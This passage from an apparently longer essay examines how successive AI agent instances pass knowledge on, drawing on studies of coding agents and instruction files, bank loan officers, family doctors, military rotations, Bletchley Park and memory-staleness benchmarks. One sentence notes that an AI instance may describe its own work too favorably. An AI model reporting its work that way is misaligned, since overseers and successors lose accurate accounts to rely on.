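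METR followed this up in August 2025 by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the same projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but METR judged that the maintainers could not have accepted any of it as it stood. The code often lacked tests or documentation, or fell short of the projects' standards of style and quality. Some of these standards were in the projects' written guidelines, so unwritten conventions explain at most part of these failures.

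By February 2026 the slowdown had probably disappeared. In a second experiment, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR concluded that this made the estimates unreliable, that the true speed-up was likely to be larger, and that it needed a different experimental design. The projects' customs had presumably not become much better documented in the meantime, so either better models could infer more of them from the code or the customs had never been the main obstacle.

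### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that documents cannot pass on the most important knowledge about a program. His argument has four steps:

1. The main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which Naur calls their theory of it. Somebody who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, can say why each part is as it is, and can respond sensibly when someone asks for a change.
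2. This understanding goes beyond anything the programmers could write down. To fit a new feature in well, they have to see how it resembles what the program already does, and there are no rules for recognising such resemblances.
3. A newcomer can therefore acquire the theory only by working closely with people who already have it.
4. When the team that has the theory breaks up, the program dies. It may go on running for years, but nobody can change it intelligently any more, and documents alone will not bring the theory back. Naur advised new teams in this position to consider starting afresh.

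Naur took his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that intelligent action does not consist in following rules. The second step resembles Collins's point about the symbol *x*, that a list of its past uses does not help with the next one.

Naur's main evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for another computer. The second group had the full text of the program, extensive documentation and the first group's advice. Even so, several of the extensions it proposed ignored facilities the design already had and would have added clumsy patches instead. The first group spotted this at once and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing structure. Some years later, after other programmers had taken over the compiler without such help, Naur found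 the original structure still visible but buried under additions that had made it useless.

The case supports the third step fairly well, but the fourth is harder to accept. Even if a new team doesn't recover the old theory, it might form one good enough to work with by reading the code, running it and seeing what breaks. Naur saw this possibility and warned that a rebuilt theory could differ from the original and so conflict with the program text. Such conflicts do happen, but the damage depends on how well the new team reads the code and how thoroughly it can test its changes. Naur was also writing about people, who need weeks to read every line of a large program.

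### Codebases written by agents

Coding agents severely test Naur's argument, because on his account the team breaks up every time a session ends. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes a software product for which Codex wrote all the code, directed by three engineers and later seven. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes reviewed before they become part of the program), and the codebase grew to around a million lines. The project probably would not have lasted past its first week if a program died whenever the instance that understood it disappeared.

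The engineers learned early that the agents could not use anything outside the repository. If they had settled a design question in a chat thread, the decision was as unavailable to an agent as it would be to an employee who joined three months later. So they moved such decisions into the repository as text. They first tried one long instruction file, but it took up context the agents needed for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directed agents to a structured set of documents, and they set up automatic checks to reject code that broke the most important rules. Agents also copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote their principles into the repository and had agents look for code that broke them.

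This counts against the strong form of Naur's conclusion, since a long series of agents that had never worked together kept extending a large program. But the same engineers stayed throughout and could explain why the program was built the way it was. The project also started from an empty repository, so there were no older conventions to discover. A project in which the people change as often as the agents would be a better test of Naur's fourth step.

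Instruction files, often called AGENTS.md, give an agent a project's conventions, such as which command runs the tests. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, contrasts two controlled tests of how much these files help. In one, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (2026), an agent attempted the same 124 tasks with and without the project's file. With the file, the agent finished in about 28 per cent less time and used 16 per cent fewer tokens.

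Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) graded the results as well in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, and their findings were less encouraging. The files raised costs by more than 20 per cent because agents explored and tested more. Bakal reports that success rates fell with both developer-written and model-generated files. The more detailed results are milder, with a small average loss for the generated files and a small average gain for the developers' own. The generated files mostly repeated what an agent could learn from the project's existing documents.

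In the same experiments, such a file was effective at conveying tool preferences. Agents used a project's preferred tool more than once per task on average when the file named it, and almost never when it didn't. Such a preference is a local convention in Lewis's sense, since another tool would have worked too, and one line was enough to pass it on. For AI agents at least, getting a successor to follow a written convention is less difficult than knowing which conventions to write down and leaving out everything else.

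Bakal, who works at Yahoo, argues that the main obstacle for coding agents in companies is how firms structure their internal knowledge, not how capable the models are. Yahoo has divided its own knowledge into 87 small packages, each covering one kind of task and loading only when an agent needs it. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that the packages saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. Estimates like these need checking against measured work, because the developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed they were saving time.

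### The planning office's habits

The three-way test from the previous section also applies to the port campaign's five examples of local convention, even though the campaign has no code to read.

| Habit of the planning office | Result of the test | What a one-line note would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Officers expect an informal draft before the formal submission | Someone could have written it down | How rough the draft may be, though earlier drafts in the record would show this |
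| Some deadlines allow a week's grace to anyone who telephones first | Someone could have written it down | Which deadlines, since the office has good reason not to publish a list |
| A junior clerk decides which items go before the committee | Someone could have written it down | Whether the same clerk still has the job |
| "Minor amendment" has a narrower meaning than in the national guidance | Partly written down at most, and nobody has worked out the rest | Where exactly the line runs |
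| Nobody raises a new issue in the last few days before a meeting | Someone could have written it down | What counts as new |

Most local conventions can be written down in a sentence or two, and a successor that read them would avoid most newcomer mistakes. But an instance has to discover a convention before it can record it, often by getting something wrong. Suppose instance 12 misses a deadline and the case officer remarks that a phone call would have been enough. If instance 12 records only that the deadline has passed, instance 40 will make the same mistake.

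"Minor amendment" is harder to learn. The officers may have learned a definition from a manual, but they have since applied it to hundreds of cases and might struggle to say what their decisions have in common. By day 100 the campaign's record may contain a dozen of its own amendments, each with the office's decision. An instance that compared them might find, for example, that the office never treats a change as minor if it affects the view from the houses. Zhou and Mockus have proposed a similar search of software projects' records for working habits, because official descriptions of those habits are usually missing or wrong.

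The campaign will eventually want to make an amendment unlike any before it. A rule drawn from a dozen cases may not cover it, which lends some support to Naur's second step. It would be sensible to ask the clerk. Any applicant can ask in the first week what the office means by "minor", and the clerk will probably be glad to explain, but the same question would sound strange on day 100, because the clerk has dealt with this applicant for months and may well have answered it before.

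## Relationships and the other party's memory

A handoff between agents changes only one side of a relationship. The person on the other side keeps the same memories and expectations as the day before. For example, a clerk who has dealt with a campaign still remembers those dealings, however much the campaign's new agent knows about them.

A good relationship with someone may mean knowing a lot about them, having their trust, or sharing an unwritten understanding of what each side can expect from the other. A campaign can keep facts about a person in its own files. Trust is in the other person's mind, so a handoff cannot delete it, though a clumsy successor can damage it. A shared understanding requires both sides to know it, so it fails if the successor never receives the campaign's half.

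### Hard and soft information

Banks often have to decide whether to lend to someone only one of their employees has met, so economists who study banks distinguish between hard and soft information. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information: Hard and Soft*, call information hard if, like a shop's sales last year, it is easy to reduce to numbers and means the same to anyone who reads it. Soft information is difficult to put into numbers, and its meaning depends on who collected it and how. A loan officer's sense that a shopkeeper is honest is soft. The officer could score the shopkeeper's honesty from one to ten, but a colleague would not know how honest a person has to be to get a seven from this officer.

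Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, argued that small firms run by a single manager have the advantage when information is soft and "cannot be credibly transmitted". Large hierarchies do better when staff can easily harden information and pass it upwards. Lending to small businesses falls sharply when large banks buy small ones, as the theory predicts.

A head office may doubt a loan officer's glowing report because the officer wants the loan approved. A successor instance has less reason to doubt its predecessor, since both work towards the same goal, and a copy of the same model probably means much the same thing by a score of seven. Soft information should therefore be easier to convey credibly between copies than between bank employees. But a score leaves out the observations behind it, which the successor would need if the shopkeeper did something odd the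 next month.

Handoffs can also make files more accurate. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found that loan officers at a commercial bank left bad news out of their internal reports when it reflected poorly on their own ability. When officers expected the bank to move their borrowers to a colleague, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because a problem hurts an officer's career more if a successor uncovers it than if the officer reports it. An AI instance has no career, but it may still describe its own work too favorably, and the next instance is well placed to notice.

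### Cooperation that rests on future dealings

A relational contract is an informal agreement that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they expect to go on dealing with each other. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, explain the logic with a simple game. The first player decides whether to trust the second, who then honours the trust or betrays it. Without trust, both get 0. If the second player honours the trust, both get 1. If the second player betrays it, that player gets 2 and the first loses 1. In a single round, the second player does best to betray, so the first should not trust.

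If the game repeats, the first player can trust until the first betrayal and never again. It then pays the second player to honour the trust as long as

r < (C − P) / (D − C)

where C is the second player's payoff in each round of cooperation, D the payoff from betrayal and P the payoff in each round after trust has gone. The interest rate r measures how heavily the player discounts future rounds, and it is higher when the relationship is more likely to end. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1. If the risk of an ending is the only reason to discount, honouring the trust pays whenever the chance of another round is better than even.

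A case officer who bends a rule for an applicant is in the position of the first player, protected only by the applicant's wish to keep her goodwill. If a successor agent acting for the applicant does not know about the favour, it may fail to return it without meaning to cheat, but the officer sees only that the applicant did not return it. Under the model's strict strategy, one such lapse ends the cooperation for good. Most people are more forgiving, although Gibbons and Henderson point out that people faced with unexpected behaviour often cannot tell a misunderstanding from an attempt to take advantage.

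They divide the difficulty of building a relational contract into credibility, which is whether the other side believes a promise, and clarity, which is whether it understands the promise in the same way. Their example of a failure of clarity is CS First Boston, an American investment bank owned by Credit Suisse. For two years the whole industry did badly, and the bank's bonuses were low but similar to those at rival banks. In the third year CS First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals. Credit Suisse raised bonuses, but they were still lower than those at rival banks. The bankers had thought the rule was to match the market, while the owners had thought it was to pay for performance. Both rules had led to the same bonuses for two years, so nobody had noticed the difference. Credit Suisse kept to its rule, and many prominent bankers left.

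Lost notes had nothing to do with that quarrel. A single agent present from the start could have misread the understanding in the same way, so such breakdowns in a campaign are not necessarily caused by handoffs.

Gibbons and Henderson also say that a participant has to know, besides its own task, what the other side could do to break the agreement, what the other side would gain by that, and what its own side stands to lose. While cooperation goes well, nobody sees the betrayals and punishments that sustain it, and a newcomer may never have seen any. Even a complete record of ninety days of friendly letters therefore doesn't show how the case officer treats an applicant who has let her down.

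### When the loan officer leaves

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, measured what happens when a bank replaces one party to a relationship. They used monthly data from 2006 to 2008 on 187,000 small borrowers at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. The bank could rarely recover much from borrowers who defaulted, so it relied on its loan officers' judgement. A central department gave each client a risk category based on hard information. The loan officer estimated how much the client could repay each month, and the bank did not formally record many of the figures behind the estimate.

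New clients went to whichever officer in the branch was free and usually stayed with that officer. Drexler and Schoar compared the same clients in months when their officer was present and months when the officer was ill, on maternity leave or gone for good. They used the clients of other officers to control for general changes over time.

When the officer was absent, a client's chance of getting a new loan in a given month fell by 1.18 percentage points from an average of about 6 per cent, a drop of a fifth. Clients applied less often, and the bank approved fewer of the applications it received. Clients who were up to date with their payments became more likely to miss one. Interest rates and the length of loans did not change.

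The fall in applications accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop in new loans. Briefing the replacement officer would not by itself have led those clients to apply. Drexler and Schoar attribute the fall in part to weaker loyalty to the bank. Another possible reason is that officers also advised clients on when to borrow, and the colleagues who covered for an absent officer may have been too busy to do so.

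Comparing types of absence gives some indication of whether a handover helps. An officer who falls seriously ill has no time to brief anyone, but one who expects a baby has months. A dismissed officer has little reason to help, while one who resigns usually gives a few weeks' notice and wants to keep a good reputation in a small industry. The figures below are changes in percentage points per month.

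| Why the officer was away | Officers | Chance of a new loan | Chance of a missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 32 | −1.19 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | +0.76 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | +0.92 |
| Resignation | 15 | −0.67 | +1.16 |

Drexler and Schoar conclude that a departure does less harm when the officer has both the time and the incentive to pass on information. The smaller drop after resignations fits this, but it is based on only 15 officers, and the difference between resignation and illness is well within the statistical uncertainty. Months of warning before a maternity leave made little difference to the drop during it. Part of the reason may be that clients applied for more loans in the month before the leave, apparently because their officers wanted to see them through the absence. The large drop after dismissals probably has more to do with the dismissed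 officers' bad loans than with lost knowledge.

Missed payments rose after every kind of loan officer absence, including resignations, where conditions for a handover were best. A departing officer can tell a colleague which shopkeeper is slow but reliable, but it is harder to pass on the shopkeeper's reluctance to let that officer down. However, when officers fell ill, their longer-standing clients did not react more strongly than newer ones, which does not fit this explanation well.

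The study did not record what the officers wrote or told each other, so it cannot show how much of the drop in lending a very good note would have prevented. Its results do suggest that a note would be most useful for clients about whom the bank has less hard information. After sudden illness, the drop in lending was less than half as large for clients with bigger loans, about whom the bank presumably had more of it.

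### When the family doctor leaves

Medicine is a cleaner case, because the patient's file is often excellent and the new doctor can read all of it. In *The Value of Specific Knowledge*, Schwab (2023) studied the adult dependants of American service members. Their family doctors at military clinics were sometimes sent overseas for a war, and the military did not choose which doctors to send by how well they treated patients. Patients generally kept the same clinic, insurance and electronic record, and only their doctor changed.

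Patients whose doctor left used 3 to 5 per cent more medical care than similar patients whose doctor stayed. For diabetics, who need a lot of coordination, the increase was 22 per cent. The increase came from patients who had seen the doctor in the previous two years. The chance of seeing a specialist in a given quarter rose by 1.7 percentage points from 33 per cent, mainly through referrals to specialists the patient had not seen before. Schwab found no change in emergency visits or hospital admissions, so there was no visible benefit or harm to patients from the extra care.

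A new doctor may refer patients more often because the file leaves something out, or because patients who do not yet trust the doctor say less or insist on a specialist. Better notes would help only with the first, and Schwab's data cannot separate the two. Schwab retells a story that an anonymous doctor posted online about a long-standing patient who seemed depressed. The doctor knew the man was fond of his dog, asked after it in passing and learned that it had died. The doctor suggested getting another dog, and the man recovered. Any medical record has room to mention that a patient is fond of his dog, but few doctors would think to include it, and a new doctor who read it might not think to ask about the dog.

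In *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (2025), Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees found much less disruption in Sweden. They followed 21,737 patients in the Skåne region after 323 family doctors had left group practices. They compared these patients both with patients at practices that had lost nobody and with patients at the same practice whose own doctor had stayed. The second comparison removes the effect of the practice having one fewer doctor. Losing their own doctor made almost no difference to how much care patients used. They had fewer phone calls with doctors and more visits to nurses, but the practice's staff shortage seems to have caused the extra nurse visits.

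Shared records alone do not explain the difference, because every doctor could read the patient's record in both the Swedish practices and the American clinics. Swedish patients are also used to seeing several doctors. Even the patients in this study, chosen because they saw one doctor regularly, had made about a quarter of their visits to someone else. They had a relationship with the practice as well as with their regular doctor. The Chilean study may also have mixed the effect of losing an officer with the effect of extra work for the remaining officers, since it had no comparison like the Swedish one within the same branch.

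The worst outcomes come from a study of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. In *The value of relationships in healthcare*, Sabety (2023) found that when these patients lost a long-standing doctor, their mortality rose by 4 per cent and their hospital admissions by 3 per cent, with greater harm after longer relationships. Schwab points out that Medicare patients whose doctor leaves may have to find a new practice, so they can also lose their receptionist, their routine and easy access to their file. A new doctor can also do some good. In Denmark, doctors who took over patients from closed practices began treating some conditions that their predecessors had apparently missed. A copy of the same model is less likely than a new doctor to notice what its predecessor missed.

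These studies measure what people lose when the file remains but the person is gone. The loss ranges from almost nothing to a good deal, depending on how much the relationship relied on one person. None of the studies compared good notes with bad ones.

### A successor with the same name

Borrowers and patients could see that they were dealing with someone new, but the port campaign's contacts may never find out that one instance has replaced another. Every instance can sign letters with the same name and open the same files, and its manner hardly varies because the weights are the same. If the case officer notices no change, she may keep trusting the agent as before, which would make this part of an AI handoff easier than a human one.

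The closest evidence comes from companies that changed the model or the rules behind a familiar assistant. In February 2023 the makers of Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role play but left the companions' names and appearance unchanged. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo et al., 2024) found that the change led users to feel their companion was no longer the same one, and that this feeling predicted mourning and a low opinion of the "new" companion. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Users kept their saved memories, but many complained that the new model was colder, and within days OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying users.

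So people can notice a change of manner even when the stored facts survive. But both cases involve users who were fond of the assistant, and users who noticed nothing had no reason to complain. A planning officer who exchanges a few businesslike emails a week would probably miss a much larger change. The campaign can also avoid most of the problem by keeping the same model for all 180 days, provided the developer still offers it.

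An unnoticed handoff between agents creates its own problem. People explain the background again to a new colleague and forgive the first few mistakes. An officer who believes she is writing to the same assistant as last month will do neither, so the successor inherits both her trust and her expectation of being remembered.

How well an agent can meet that expectation depends on whether anything prompts it to look. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 500 questions about facts scattered through long conversation histories between a user and an assistant. Some of the facts change in a later conversation, and the right answer to some questions is that the user never said. The commercial assistants and models of the time were about 30 per cent less accurate when they had to remember information over many sessions. Memory systems built since answer most of the questions correctly.

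The assistant can tell from those questions what to search for. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary dealings between people. A user mentions a preference, talks about other things and then makes a request to which the preference is relevant, without repeating it. After ten turns of a single conversation, most models respected the preference in fewer than one case in ten. They did better when reminded in the prompt to consider the user's preferences. The models date from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents. But relationships require the same unprompted recall, because a person who has done someone a favour rarely asks whether they remember it.

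### The favour on day 40

On day 40 of the port campaign, the noise report is two days late. Instance 40 calls the case officer, who sighs, says the committee papers have not gone out yet, and accepts the report. She asks for nothing in return. That evening the instance writes in its note, "Noise report submitted and accepted."

On day 90 the officer writes to ask whether the port would mind delaying its hearing by two weeks, because the agenda is overcrowded. Instance 90 checks the timetable, sees that the delay would be inconvenient, and replies with a courteous letter giving three reasons to keep the original date. Everything in the letter is true, but the officer reads it as a refusal from the applicant she helped in the spring, and she sees no reason to accept anything late from the port again.

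Instance 40 could have prevented this with a longer note saying that the officer took the report two days late after a phone call, that this was inconvenient for her, and that the campaign should agree to any small request she makes. Putting the note on a page about the officer would have helped, if every instance read that page before writing to her. Instance 90 was working on hearing dates and had no reason to search for noise reports, so it would have missed an entry under "noise". The page would need updating if the officer changed jobs or the campaign returned the favour.

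Even a good note would not settle how much the campaign owes her. A fortnight's delay may be a fair return for two days' grace, or far more than she is entitled to expect. Instance 40 did not know, and an agent that had worked on the case without a break would also have to guess. The record contains what she said on the phone, but she may not have decided at the time what the favour was worth.

The campaign could settle some of this by thanking her in writing on day 41 and offering to help if the timetable ever became difficult. Both sides would then have the same text. But she may not want a letter on file that describes the grace as a personal favour, particularly when the objectors' lawyers often request documents. Thanking her warmly by phone would be more natural, but then the only written account would be the campaign's own.

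If instance 90 finds out about the favour after it has sent the letter, it can still apologise and agree to the new date. A human team could excuse the mistake by explaining that a new colleague was handling the file and did not know. The same explanation would be true here, but the officer would learn from it that the assistant she thought she knew had been replaced fifty times since she took the noise report.

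## Models of an adversary and how fast they expire

The objectors' lawyers in the port campaign, unlike the case officer, are better off if the applicant doesn't understand them. They may change their methods once they see that it does. An adversary model is a working picture of how a particular opponent thinks, acts and responds. It covers the opponent's habits, aims and limits (such as a shortage of money or staff), and its likely reply to each move the campaign might make. Opponents rarely explain themselves, so nearly all of this is inference, and a good model includes the evidence for each part.

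Local conventions and relationships change too, but rarely because somebody wants to defeat the people who rely on them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each week that the lawyers abandon a given habit. The chance that the habit survives n weeks is 0.95^n, which falls below a half in 14 weeks and to 16 per cent by the end of the 36-week campaign. Better notes would not change those figures, because a note can be perfectly preserved after the lawyers have dropped the habit it describes. Acting on the knowledge may make it go out of date even sooner, because the lawyers have less reason to send a late document request if the campaign is always ready for one.

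A successor with an outdated model of the lawyers can do worse than one with no model. Knowing nothing about them, an instance has to prepare for several possibilities, but a misinformed instance prepares for the wrong possibility and may explain away signs of a change.

In some contests, a player doesn't need a model of the adversary. In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. It approximated an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, so it didn't need a model of any of the four. Each evening the professionals compared notes on the weaknesses they had found, but overnight the program calculated better replies to the bet sizes they had used, and by the next day the weaknesses were often gone. Nobody knows an equilibrium strategy for a lawsuit or a war, so people fighting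 one depend much more on what they know about the other side.

### Short tours in three wars

Military rotations resemble handoffs between instances because a fresh unit takes over an unfinished fight from one that is leaving. According to CSBA (2004), a Washington defence think tank, most American soldiers in Vietnam served for a year, and the Army moved them in and out of combat units one at a time. Each unit therefore usually had some members who knew the area. Staggering the departures did not prevent the loss of knowledge, to judge by John Paul Vann, one of the earliest American advisers there. He complained that America did not have twelve years' experience in Vietnam but "one year's experience twelve times over". John Sopko, the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, quoted Vann in a speech that SIGAR (2018) published, and called the same loss in Afghanistan an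 "annual lobotomy".

In Iraq and Afghanistan, whole units usually arrived and left together. This was better for trust between soldiers, but it meant that most of the people who knew a district left at about the same time. Army units typically spent 12 to 15 months in Iraq and units from other services spent six to nine, according to War on the Rocks, and they rarely returned to the same area. Most spent much of the tour learning the area or preparing for the next unit's arrival.

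To limit the loss, outgoing and incoming units worked side by side during a "relief in place", which ended with a formal transfer of authority. DVIDS's *Troop Rotation to Iraq Continues, Units Assuming Control* (2004) describes new units learning their missions this way during a rotation of more than 250,000 people. The overlap was a chance to pass on experience and contacts as well as orders. Emery's opinion piece *Afghanistan Counterinsurgency* complains that there was typically very little time for this and that departing units usually took their files with them. If so, new units often lost both the files and the people who could explain them. The security news service OODA Loop (2004) reported concern during the 2004 rotation that the military would lose intelligence on insurgents.

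*Staffing the Mission* (SIGAR, 2024), an inspector general's review of two decades of American staffing in Afghanistan, found that new military advisers generally needed several months to win their Afghan counterparts' trust, which often left six to nine months for useful advice. Police advisers frequently had little or no contact with their predecessors or successors. Some advisers contradicted what their predecessors had told the Afghans, which colleagues called "advisor fratricide". In 2013, newly arrived staff requested $195.2 million for cargo trucks for the Afghan army. They did not know that Washington had already approved an identical request from their predecessors, and they bought trucks that nobody needed. *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (Army Times, 2023) cites an earlier SIGAR finding that new trainers often knew little about what the Afghans had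 already learned.

One line in a shared file would have prevented the truck purchase, but better files would have helped less with a pattern that a senior official described to SIGAR. Each new unit began by saying the situation was difficult, reported progress halfway through, and left convinced it had turned a corner. Then the next unit arrived and also said the situation was difficult. A newcomer who believed the departing unit's last report would have inherited an account biased by that unit's wish to have succeeded.

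SIGAR suggests that departing staff write detailed exit memos for a searchable database, and that their replacements be required to read them. SIGAR is less sure that longer tours would have helped, partly because many officials rarely left the embassy compound. A few civilians had advised NATO's headquarters in Kabul for seven years or more. The security analyst Jonathan Schroden told SIGAR that nobody listened to them, because newcomers took their caution for pessimism.

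These findings mostly concern allies, contracts and projects. There is less evidence about knowledge of the enemy, and it suggests that even a unit that stayed for five years would have had to keep revising what it knew. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) studied declassified records of roadside bombs in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. The United States invested heavily in countermeasures during those years, yet the bombs did not become less effective, apparently because the insurgents kept changing their devices and tactics. In Military Times' *Stryker soldiers say commanders failed them* (2013), a soldier says that the enemy in the Arghandab district adapted to American tactics "faster and more effectively than anyone expected". Neither source compares units at the start and end of their tours, so neither can show how much the rotations added to the difficulty.

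The closest quantitative study of violence around a handover is *Security Transitions*, by Fetzer, Vanden Eynde and colleagues, which examines the transfer of districts from foreign to Afghan forces. The transfer happened in stages, so the researchers could compare districts at different points in the process. Insurgent violence fell sharply when Afghan forces took formal responsibility, then surged when the foreign troops physically left. The researchers argue that the insurgents held back on purpose to make the withdrawal easier. Because a different army took over, the study does not measure what is lost when one American unit replaces another. But an Afghan commander who judged the enemy by the quiet months would have been badly wrong.

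### The card indexes at Bletchley Park

Written knowledge of an opponent worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. German forces enciphered radio messages on the Enigma machine and for most of the war changed its main settings every day, so Monday's setting was no use for Tuesday's messages. The operators' habits lasted much longer, and Bletchley's staff, who worked in shifts around the clock, kept records of them for one another.

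Gordon Welchman, who ran the codebreaking section Hut 6, describes some of the German operators' habits in *The Hut Six Story* (1982). Operators were supposed to choose certain letters at random for each message, but some used neighbouring keys or a girlfriend's name. Some stations sent the same routine phrases at the same time each day. These phrases gave the codebreakers "cribs", pieces of probable German text to test against the cipher. A shift that knew which station sent which phrase could start each morning with a likely crib.

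Hut 3 turned decrypted army and air force messages into intelligence. Its clerks copied names, units, places and equipment from the messages on to index cards, so an officer who met an unfamiliar name could look up earlier mentions of it. Such knowledge could become useful years later. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence, had noticed that one company of a German signals regiment tended to work on new radio and radar equipment, and asked Bletchley to watch for it. In 1943 the company turned up on the Baltic coast, where it was tracking test flights of the V-1 flying bomb.

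Changes in German procedure sometimes made part of this knowledge useless. In May 1940 the Germans changed how operators sent message settings, which ended Hut 6's main method overnight. But the operators kept their old habits, and Hut 6 used those to read messages again within weeks. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could read almost none of their traffic for ten months. It began reading the traffic again after British sailors captured a codebook for weather reports, which supplied new cribs.

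Bletchley had two advantages that a campaign may lack. First, the Germans did not know that anyone was reading their messages, so they had little reason to give up the habits the British were exploiting. To keep the secret, before attacking a convoy they had read about, the British might send an aircraft where the convoy's crew would see it, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it. Second, many of the staff stayed for years, and the people on a given shift had usually been at work the day before. The indexes worked for readers who already knew the subject well, and nobody tested them on newcomers.

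### AI agents in repeated games

Language models can learn how an opponent plays during a game, but they don't always act on it. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) had models play simple games repeatedly against the same partner. In one game, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. When the partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred. It could predict the alternation after a few rounds if asked, and it began to alternate too when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In another game, which rewards mutual cooperation but tempts each player to cheat, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 is an old model, but an agent of any strength could make the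 same mistake by relying on a true observation for too long.

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that writes several guesses about another player's strategy in ordinary language and uses each to predict what the player will do next. It raises or lowers each guess's score depending on whether the prediction comes true, and revises its picture of the player accordingly. The agent did worse when the researchers removed this scoring and revision. The games were short and gave frequent feedback, so the agent could test a guess many times. Lawyers in a planning dispute might give the campaign one chance a month to test a guess.

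### Stored beliefs after the facts change

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested when a memory becomes worse than none. An agent faces a series of 160 tasks and has to choose the right tool for each. For 40 of those tasks, the "full reversal" phase, the tool that used to work no longer does, and the agent can't see this beforehand. An agent with append-only memory, which keeps every old entry in use, succeeded on 21 per cent of these 40 tasks, compared with 31 per cent for an agent with no memory. Append-only memory had done well while the facts were stable. Fixed rules, not a language model, chose the tools, so the test isolates the effect of the memory but can't show how a capable model would react after several failures in a row.

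Replacing old entries with newer ones did not help here, and that method also scored 21 per cent. It stored only successes, and an agent that keeps choosing the wrong tool has no new success to store. The researchers' own system, TEPA, scored 95 per cent because it withdraws beliefs that stop working. It counts how often evidence has supported a belief (s) and contradicted it (f), and estimates the belief's reliability as

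(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Once it has enough observations, TEPA withdraws a belief if this estimate falls below 0.3 or if the belief's recent success rate falls below 34 per cent. The check on recent results matters because a belief with ten successes would need 25 failures to bring the overall estimate below 0.3. TEPA archives withdrawn beliefs and can restore them if the evidence changes again.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which outdated memory does more harm than good:

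ξη > b

Here ξ is the chance that the agent retrieves the outdated item, η is the chance that it then follows it, and b is the benefit of the information in memory that is still true. A campaign can reduce ξ by taking old notes out of use, and η by labelling them clearly. Both require someone to recognise that a new fact affects an old note. TEPA relies on labels for this, and its score fell to 78 per cent when the researchers corrupted 20 per cent of them.

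Opponents rarely announce that they have changed, so the tests in *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the lawyers' case. *STALE* uses 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact untrue without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers asked each model whether the user still cycled, requested something that assumed the user did (such as a bicycle maintenance plan), and asked for advice that depended on the answer (such as a plan for the week's commute).

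Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, with 55 per cent overall. When both remarks were about the same thing, such as where the user lived, it answered the direct question correctly 92 per cent of the time but rejected the false assumption only 30 per cent of the time. When the change followed indirectly, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69 and 14 per cent. Google and others have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date. The difference between the two questions still matters for handoffs, because a predecessor's instruction can contain a false assumption. If a note reads "keep Thursday free for the lawyers' usual request", the successor has to question whether that request will come.

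It seems to help if an agent checks old notes when new evidence arrives, rather than leaving that to later readers. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, an existing memory system, usually stored the new fact beside the old one. It found the related old entry in about 60 per cent of cases but marked only 3 per cent of those entries as needing an update. Their prototype decides whether each old belief still holds as new evidence arrives, and also looks for other beliefs the evidence might affect. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small and dated model, from 9 to 68 per cent.

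Such a check can only correct the notes it finds. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model rewrote or deleted old entries as new ones arrived, and 95 per cent of searches then returned the current version of a fact first. This fell to 71 per cent when new entries could use a short form of a name, because the search failed to match them with older entries under the full name. An adversary file could easily have the same problem if one instance writes "the objectors' solicitors" and another uses the firm's name.

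Dates on notes can help a model, but they can also mislead it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small models an outdated note together with a current, authoritative source. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, ignored the note when it was plainly old. When the note was made to look newer than the source, the model followed it in up to 100 per cent of cases, and even a one-day difference had a large effect. In a separate comparison that included such conflicts, adding each item's source and date raised this model's accuracy from 41 to 95 per cent, and removing the outdated item raised it to 100 per cent. Today's leading models are much larger and may be harder to fool. But the risk is real in a chain of notes, because an instance that copies an old claim into a newly dated note makes the claim look new.

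An agent can stop using an outdated item without deleting it. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a memory can stop guiding current decisions but remain valid as history. If the memory is about an opponent, that history may become useful again.

### The lawyers change their habit

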